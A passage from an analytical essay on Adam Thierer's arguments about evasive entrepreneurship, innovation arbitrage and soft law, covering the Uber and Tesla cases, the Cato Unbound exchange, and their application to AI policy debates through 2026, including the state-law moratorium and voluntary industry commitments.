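The taxi story supports a weaker claim, because a company has a reason to fight only the rules it can profit from changing. Barry and Pollman doubt that anyone could build a business around fundamental tax reform. Encrypted messaging protects people from some surveillance, but no app can make a president seek approval from Congress before going to war.

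Companies may also stop fighting once they have what they need. Tesla won a law in New Jersey that let it open as many as four dealerships. The law applied only to companies that made zero-emission cars and had been licensed by the state before 2014, which in practice meant Tesla. A sympathetic review of Thierer's book from AIER, a free-market institute, contrasts evasive entrepreneurs with rent seekers, who profit from political favours, but Tesla's law makes the two hard to distinguish.

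The scholar Taylor Owen raised a different worry in *Disruptive Power* (2015). He argued that digital innovators can now influence huge numbers of people without many of the constraints that societies have developed for states. Thierer quotes him and replies that there is much to gain from this change, which doesn't address who checks the innovators.

### The Cato Unbound exchange

In August 2020 the Cato Institute's online journal asked three writers to respond to Thierer. The sociologist Mikayla Novak mostly extended his argument, using Black Lives Matter to show that phones and social media strengthen voice as well as exit. The other two disagreed with him more.

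Ilya Somin, a law professor at George Mason University, welcomed digital exit but argued in Cato Unbound that it cannot replace the freedom to move, because where people live still determines most of their rights and much of what they can earn. He cited estimates that free migration would roughly double world economic output. He thought leaving is probably the only political choice available to the third of humanity under authoritarian rule. Thierer agreed "wholeheartedly" and added that innovation arbitrage gives people more bargaining power even when they have no perfect exit. He also praised sanctuary cities, which decline to help enforce certain national laws, but complained that people support them only for causes they already like. Somin answered that even hypocritical sanctuaries protect people.

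The writer Max Borders criticized Thierer for not going far enough. He quoted Thierer's statement that entrepreneurs need "a clear green light from policymakers" and asked what happens if policymakers never give one. Borders wanted innovators to build alternatives in money, schooling and health care that would make officials redundant, while Thierer only wanted officials to respond better. Thierer replied that this sounded like anarchism and would frighten off potential supporters. He wrote that some agencies will be around for a long time, so reformers need a backup plan, and he counted ride-hailing as a real but partial win. Borders answered in Cato Unbound's *Stoking the Fire* (2020) that Thierer relies on legislators and voters for change, while he himself relies on innovators and the people who adopt their products.

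Borders was unfair in one respect, since Thierer plainly defends launching without permission. But Borders did find a real tension in Thierer's argument. Evasion counts as reform, in Thierer's sense, only if officials eventually change the rules or stop enforcing them, so the entrepreneurs still need the state's approval in the end. Nobody in the exchange pressed the opposite objection, that a company might have no right to overrule an elected council.

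### Consent, harm and punishment

Thierer answers that objection by arguing that evasion brings policy closer to the consent of the governed. Barry and Pollman explain how it could. Taxi owners organise to keep a limit on cabs, while riders are too scattered to fight it. Uber made it easy for riders to object. Barry and Pollman think popular support is usually a good sign, but list exceptions. In one hypothetical, a town's voters back a company that wants weaker limits on water pollution, because the river carries the pollution to other cities. They also ask whether a campaign that a company plans and pays for should be called "grassroots". Overall, they expect regulatory entrepreneurship to make government more responsive to business, and think whether that is good or bad depends on one's view of business.

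The objection from consent is weaker where people can't vote. In 1978, farmers in a village in Anhui, China, risked jail by secretly dividing their collective land among households. Elert and Henrekson report that the village grew as much grain the next year as in the previous five years combined, and the government later adopted a similar system nationally. Uber's managers, by contrast, could have lobbied or sued before they launched.

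Evasion can harm other people. Uber often pushed for less insurance and less rigorous background checks than regulators wanted, and a pedestrian hit by an underinsured driver never agreed to that risk. Taxi drivers had paid more than $1 million for some New York medallions, the permits to operate a cab, and lost much of that money when Uber arrived. Elert and Henrekson point out that if evasion creates enough new wealth, a government could use some of it to compensate the losers, but that requires the government to act.

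The clearest case of harm involves self-driving vehicles. In his 2016 essay, Thierer described how Otto, a start-up, tested a driverless truck in Nevada after the state warned that this would break its rules. Uber bought Otto that August. In December, Uber put self-driving cars on San Francisco's streets without the state's testing permit. When California revoked the cars' registrations, Uber moved them to Arizona, whose governor welcomed them. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board mainly blamed the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, but also listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and Arizona's insufficient oversight as contributing causes.

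A California permit might not have prevented a similar death there. Thierer would also point to the harm caused by delay. He and Caleb Watney projected that slowing the deployment of automated cars by 5 percent would lead to 15,500 additional deaths over 31 years. That figure depends on the cars being much safer than human drivers. It is a reason to want safe cars soon, but it only weakly supports letting a company choose the state with the least oversight.

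Most of these companies don't deserve the comparison with civil disobedience. Martin Luther King Jr. held that a person who breaks an unjust law should do it openly and accept the penalty, out of respect for law in general. Thierer's definition also includes rules that people merely find annoying. Uber removed most of the penalty by paying its drivers' fines. Yishan Wong, a former chief executive of Reddit, advised start-ups that executives who break a minor law risk little more than the company itself. Uber also acted in secret at times, and in 2017 it admitted using software called Greyball to hide its cars from officials trying to catch its drivers. The Anhui farmers acted in secret too, but they faced the punishment themselves.

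Finally, most of the famous cases are successes. Elert and Henrekson acknowledge that they may have picked "winners", and that many evasive ventures do badly and change nothing. Napster, which distributed music online, and Aereo, which distributed television, both went bankrupt after losing in court. *Two sides to the evasion* (Elert, Henrekson and Wernberg, 2016) studies The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site whose founders went to prison. The R Street Institute's *Adam Thierer on Evasive Entrepreneurship as Technology Liberation*, the notes to a podcast with Thierer, concedes that bad actors use evasion too and names Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the crypto exchange FTX from the Bahamas. His customers' losses came from fraud, but the offshore base probably made the fraud harder to spot.

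Elert and Henrekson offer a sensible test: evasion tends to raise welfare when the rule is obsolete or protects a special interest, and to lower it when the rule works as it should. But the company, which has money at stake, is the first to apply the test.

### From defiance to soft law

To avoid permanent conflict, Thierer advises officials to treat disobedience as a chance to learn which rules no longer fit, to be reasonable about marginal violations and to focus on serious harms. Since evasion and the pacing problem both weaken hard law, he expects agencies to turn to soft law. An agency that can't easily punish a company can still invite it to talk, and a company that has grown large may want the certainty that talks could bring.

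However, a company that has profited from ignoring binding rules has little reason to follow voluntary ones. Guidance can also provoke evasion. The letter to Hotz "strongly" encouraged him to delay rather than ordering him to, but he took it as a threat and looked for a way around the agency. In Thierer's favourite example, California settled its dispute with Uber by writing new binding rules rather than soft law.

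## The ideas applied to artificial intelligence

Thierer expected artificial intelligence (AI) to be governed mostly by soft law, as drones and driverless cars had been. In 2022 he contrasted governance "on the books", meaning hard law, with governance "on the ground", meaning what companies, professional bodies and standards organisations do from day to day. He borrowed the terms from a 2011 article on privacy by Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan. Congress had tried and failed for at least a dozen years to pass a general privacy law. Meanwhile, companies appointed chief privacy officers, and the membership of their professional association grew past 50,000. Thierer thought AI legislation would be just as hard to pass, and that even people who wanted strict rules therefore needed a backup plan.

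Thierer was right about Congress, which still hasn't passed a comprehensive AI law, but less right about the states, whose laws have taken up much of his time since.

### Forbearance first

Thierer (2023), in *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right*, argued that governments should treat AI entrepreneurs as innocent until proven guilty. The following month Thierer (2023), in *Flexible, Pro-Innovation Governance Strategies for Artificial Intelligence*, proposed alternatives to writing new rules. He thinks forbearance will often be the best first option. If harm occurs, agencies and courts can use existing laws and powers, such as civil rights statutes, consumer protection law and product recalls. In February 2023, for example, Tesla recalled 362,000 vehicles over its "Full Self-Driving" software after the federal road safety agency investigated.

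For problems that existing law doesn't settle, Thierer wants the NTIA and NIST to form a standing committee that brings companies, academics and activists together as needed. These two Commerce Department agencies have hosted most such talks. Engineering and standards bodies would write much of the detail, and officials would add binding rules only for serious harms that these methods had failed to address. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2026) also favours voluntary standards, calling them the most promising "second-best" approach when practical constraints rule out ideal governance.

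Thierer's favourite example of soft law for AI is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and reducing the risks of an AI system. In March 2024 he praised it to a House subcommittee as a flexible way to help developers craft standards. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 encouraged federal agencies to use the framework, and Thierer accepted this, according to R Street's *Welcome to the Techlash*. But he worried, in a remark quoted in R Street's *Safety First*, that agencies would gradually turn voluntary guidelines into "a sort of back-door regulatory regime".

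State legislatures have since done something similar openly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Incentives or Obligations?* describes state laws that refer companies to NIST's framework or an international standard, so that following it can affect whether a court finds a company negligent or how much it pays in damages. Thierer objected that Congress had not authorised Biden's order. That objection doesn't apply when an elected legislature votes to give a voluntary standard legal weight.

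In the same testimony Thierer said that Congress and the Clinton administration had allowed digital technologies to be "born free" in the 1990s, and he wanted the same for AI. The label fits a chatbot fairly well but fits a medical or driverless system badly, because the medical and car industries already had regulators, and Thierer himself observes that a driverless car is still a car. He also relies on existing law to deal with AI's harms, so "born free" can only mean free of new rules written specifically for AI.

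Thierer makes little use of the idea of evasion in his work on AI, probably because AI has few rules of its own to evade. He relies more on innovation arbitrage, arguing that if one government clamps down on AI, others will welcome the developers. He also cites competition with China as a reason for the United States not to clamp down.

### Existential risk

In March 2023 the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, Thierer (2023) replied that pauses and bans were futile because many countries would never agree to them while their adversaries were advancing. He also rejected a global regulator and mass surveillance of AI research. He instead proposed constant communication between governments, developers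 and professional bodies, with treaties for some malicious uses. He wrote that bureaucracy would probably have to give way to "adhocracy", with solutions improvised as problems arose.

Thierer allowed for precaution in particular uses, such as pervasive automated policing with facial recognition. He also warned that sweeping controls could themselves create existential risks by starting conflicts between countries or blocking inventions that would protect people from other dangers.

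Thierer usually prefers to let people try things and correct the mistakes afterward, through lawsuits for example. That works only if society survives the mistakes, so his case against a pause in AI development depends heavily on the claim that nobody could enforce one. Enforcement is a serious problem for a pause, but also for soft law, his alternative, since a government that would refuse or break a treaty has even less reason to follow an informal norm. Soft law could still help where rivals want the same thing, such as keeping dangerous systems away from terrorists, but it offers little where each side thinks it gains by going faster.

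The number of countries that refuse also matters less if only a few can build the most powerful systems. But those few include the United States and China, whose rivalry Thierer has in mind.

### A learning period for legislators

By 2024 the states were moving faster than Congress to regulate AI, and Thierer proposed a "learning period", a temporary ban on certain new rules. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why Both Sides Are Right and Wrong About a Moratorium*, he was the first to propose it. The ban would block any new general-purpose AI regulator, licensing schemes, open-ended liability for algorithms, and state and local rules that interfered with a national market.

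In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Thierer (2025) told a House committee that a moratorium would give small companies and open-source developers room to grow, and give officials time to find out which problems need new rules. Existing laws would still apply. At a minimum, he wanted to stop states from regulating the power or capabilities of the largest models, as California's legislature had tried to do in 2024 with a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. He also wanted to block laws like Colorado's, which regulates AI in "consequential decisions" to prevent discrimination. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, had signed that law but warned of the harm a patchwork of state laws could do and asked Congress for a national approach.

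Thierer's main evidence for a patchwork was that state and local lawmakers had introduced more than 900 AI-related bills by the end of March 2025, compared with 743 in all of 2024. But many bills never pass, and the count includes some that would burden nobody. He did not give the number of binding laws that conflict, which would be a better measure.

He cited two precedents. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 stopped states from imposing discriminatory taxes on online commerce, and a 2004 law limited federal regulation of commercial human spaceflight. Both show that Congress can hold back regulation of a young industry, but they also give some reason to worry about how long a learning period would last. Congress made the tax ban permanent in 2016, and the spaceflight provision expires in 2028, 24 years after it began.

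In 2025 House Republicans put a moratorium into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. According to R Street's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (2025), it would have barred states, cities and counties for ten years from enforcing laws that specifically target AI systems. The moratorium covered only part of Thierer's idea, since he had also proposed limits on new federal rules. He supported it in *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws* and stressed that states could still pass rules that applied to all technologies alike.

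More than 140 organisations signed a letter against the moratorium, arguing that it could let AI companies cause untold harm without consequences. Brookings' *States are legislating AI, but a moratorium could stall their progress* (2025) noted that both Republican and Democratic states were writing laws to protect consumers. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* describes its defeat as a sign of deeper tensions over who should govern AI.

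The moratorium fits poorly with the rest of Thierer's argument. He counts deregulation as hard law, and by the same definition preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, is hard law too, because it needs a statute and binds the states. If Congress is too slow and divided to regulate AI, it is probably too slow and divided to preempt the states, and so far it has been. Yet Thierer told Congress in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* that it had to act promptly.

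Thierer could answer that a moratorium is easier to write than a regulatory code because legislators don't have to predict what AI will do. That is partly true, but a ban on AI-specific laws has to define AI, which in 2024 he called perhaps the greatest policy challenge of all. A definition that Congress wrote in 2025 would have had to last until 2035.

The state bills also pose a difficulty for the idea of the pacing problem. Thierer complained in 2023 that law could not keep up with AI, and by 2025 that it had arrived too early. Both can be true, since Congress and the California legislature can move at different speeds, and a law can be quick and bad. On the Lawfare podcast, he told the host, Kevin Frazier, that it was a "weird situation" for states and cities to regulate a national and global technology so aggressively. That complaint is reasonable, but it concerns which government should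 act and how well, not whether law is slow.

### Washington intervenes

In June 2026 the Trump administration issued Executive Order 14409, which asks companies to submit their most advanced models to the government for a risk assessment up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. In *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, an article for the Federation of American Scientists, Liu (2026) calls the order a textbook example of soft law. Companies may decline, and the order forbids mandatory licensing.

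That month the government also showed that it had stronger tools. After Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, took down a model, Thierer and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute criticised what they saw as an "arbitrary, unexplained deployment of export control authority". Export controls let the government restrict who abroad can receive sensitive technology. The two predicted that companies would delay new models if this continued, according to R Street's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026). They wrote that officials should not hang a sword of Damocles over every AI company without indicating "when it might drop or why".

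This is a fair complaint, but it is hard to reconcile with Thierer's earlier enthusiasm for adhocracy. In 2023 he used the term to mean voluntary coordination among many organisations, while in 2026 he was objecting to coercion. But officials who improvise don't always keep to voluntary measures. Published criteria, stated reasons and a right of appeal would address the complaint, and all three are features of hard law. Even without an AI statute, officials could control developers by using powers that Congress had granted for other purposes.

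In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, pause advanced AI development indefinitely and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. In R Street's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), Thierer and Nicholas Thielman called these some of the most radical interventions in any American bill. They pointed to a projected $10.3 trillion of investment in AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2032. They also accused Sanders of contradicting himself, because he had earlier proposed that the public take a half share in the leading AI companies, and a pause would make that share less valuable.

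The objection to an open-ended pause under criminal penalties is strong, because the bill would give a single department enormous power over research. The charge of contradiction is weaker, because someone can want the public to share the profits of today's AI and also want to stop companies from building something far more powerful. The investment figure indicates how much a pause might cost, but not the likelihood of the disaster the sponsors want to prevent.

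After Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, Thierer predicted in the R Street Institute's review of the results that they would prefer investigations and subpoenas to a comprehensive AI law. He expected the states to pass more rules on chatbots, deepfakes and algorithmic pricing, and to begin regulating robots. He also expected state and local moratoriums on data centres to become more onerous. Supporters of those moratoriums could adapt his argument for a learning period to justify halting construction, rather than regulation, while officials learn.

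### Whether companies keep their promises

Thierer's preference for soft law is easier to defend if companies do what they say they will. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University made the most comprehensive early survey of AI soft law, which Thierer cites. They collected 634 programmes, almost all recent, and found that governments had started more than a third of them. The programmes largely agreed on values such as transparency, security and avoiding bias, and Thierer emphasises that agreement. But about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring that they were carried out.

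A programme without a public enforcement mechanism hasn't necessarily failed, since a company may enforce its code privately, but outsiders can't easily check whether it does. Thierer accepts that putting principles into practice is the major challenge for soft law. He relays the Arizona State scholars' suggestions, which include ethics committees, ethics officers, outside advisers and whistleblower protection.

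His own examples suggest that such bodies get their influence from the public embarrassment they can cause a company. Google set up an outside advisory council on AI in 2019 and closed it in less than a week after protests over some of its members. In 2022 Axon, which makes Tasers, announced a plan for drones that could stun school shooters, against its ethics board's advice. Nine board members publicly resigned, and Axon then halted the project. The board had no power to stop the company, but its members could embarrass it by leaving. That pressure works when the product is conspicuous and the company cares about its reputation, but it would probably have much less effect on a routine decision about testing.

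In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani graded 16 companies on their public disclosures, using a detailed scoring guide based on eight commitments that companies had made to the Biden White House starting in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. They averaged 17 percent on this commitment, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Some may have had good security that they preferred not to describe, but the public gets little assurance from a promise that outsiders cannot verify.

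Companies can also withdraw their promises. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development, which had been among the most demanding in the industry. A company that pauses alone falls behind its rivals, and Thierer cites the same competitive pressure in arguing against national pauses. This suggests that soft law is weakest where keeping a promise would put a company at a competitive disadvantage.

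The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the largest current test of Thierer's ideas. President Trump and leading companies signed this set of voluntary commitments on 29 September 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) On 3 December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors should be in place a month before the standards they might apply. The accord has much of what Thierer asks for, since the government brings the companies together and they agree to act. It also has deadlines and outside auditors, which most of the 634 programmes lacked. No deadline had passed by early December, so it was too early to tell whether the companies would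 comply.

Liu offers an explanation of when voluntary measures last. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework was voluntary for federal agencies until President Trump ordered them to use it in 2017. The White House budget office could then cut technology funding for agencies that used it poorly. The framework then spread to companies through government contracts, and states including Ohio and Utah gave firms that followed it a defence against some lawsuits. President Obama's Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights of 2012 also began as a voluntary code, but it covered companies that did not depend on government money. In 2015 the administration drafted a bill to make the code binding, but no member of Congress sponsored the bill.

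Two cases can't establish a rule, and privacy was more divisive than cybersecurity. But the comparison is useful for AI because the government buys a lot of it and could make safety practices a condition of its contracts. Liu wants officials to plan from the start for soft law to harden. Thierer would see some versions of that plan as the back door he warned about in 2023.

### The pacing problem as a reason to regulate sooner

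Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, and others have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same pacing problem. They argue that if law is slow and AI is fast, governments should start regulating earlier. Suppose a binding rule takes five years to write and a dangerous capability is three years away. A legislature that starts today will have a rule two years after the capability arrives, while one that waits for proof of harm will have no rule for at least five years after the harm begins.

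Thierer argues that an AI rule begun today may address the wrong thing by the time officials finish it. If regulators can't foresee what AI will look like in five years, starting sooner won't keep their rule from becoming obsolete, and it may stop the experiments that would have shown them what to regulate. He accepts that some advance restrictions may eventually become more necessary. Until then, he would rely on existing law and on soft law that people can revise quickly.

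Which side is right depends largely on the kind of rule. Thierer's answer is persuasive against detailed technical requirements, such as a fixed limit on a model's size, but much less so against laws that require developers to report accidents, open their systems to auditors or protect whistleblowers, since these don't require predicting how the technology will work. A legislature can also give an agency the power to act later, as California's did before the Waymo ban. Thierer has reason to fear that officials would abuse such powers over AI, and the export control episode in June supports him. But those officials were using a broad, older authority, and a narrower law with published criteria might have restrained them better than the absence of an AI law did.
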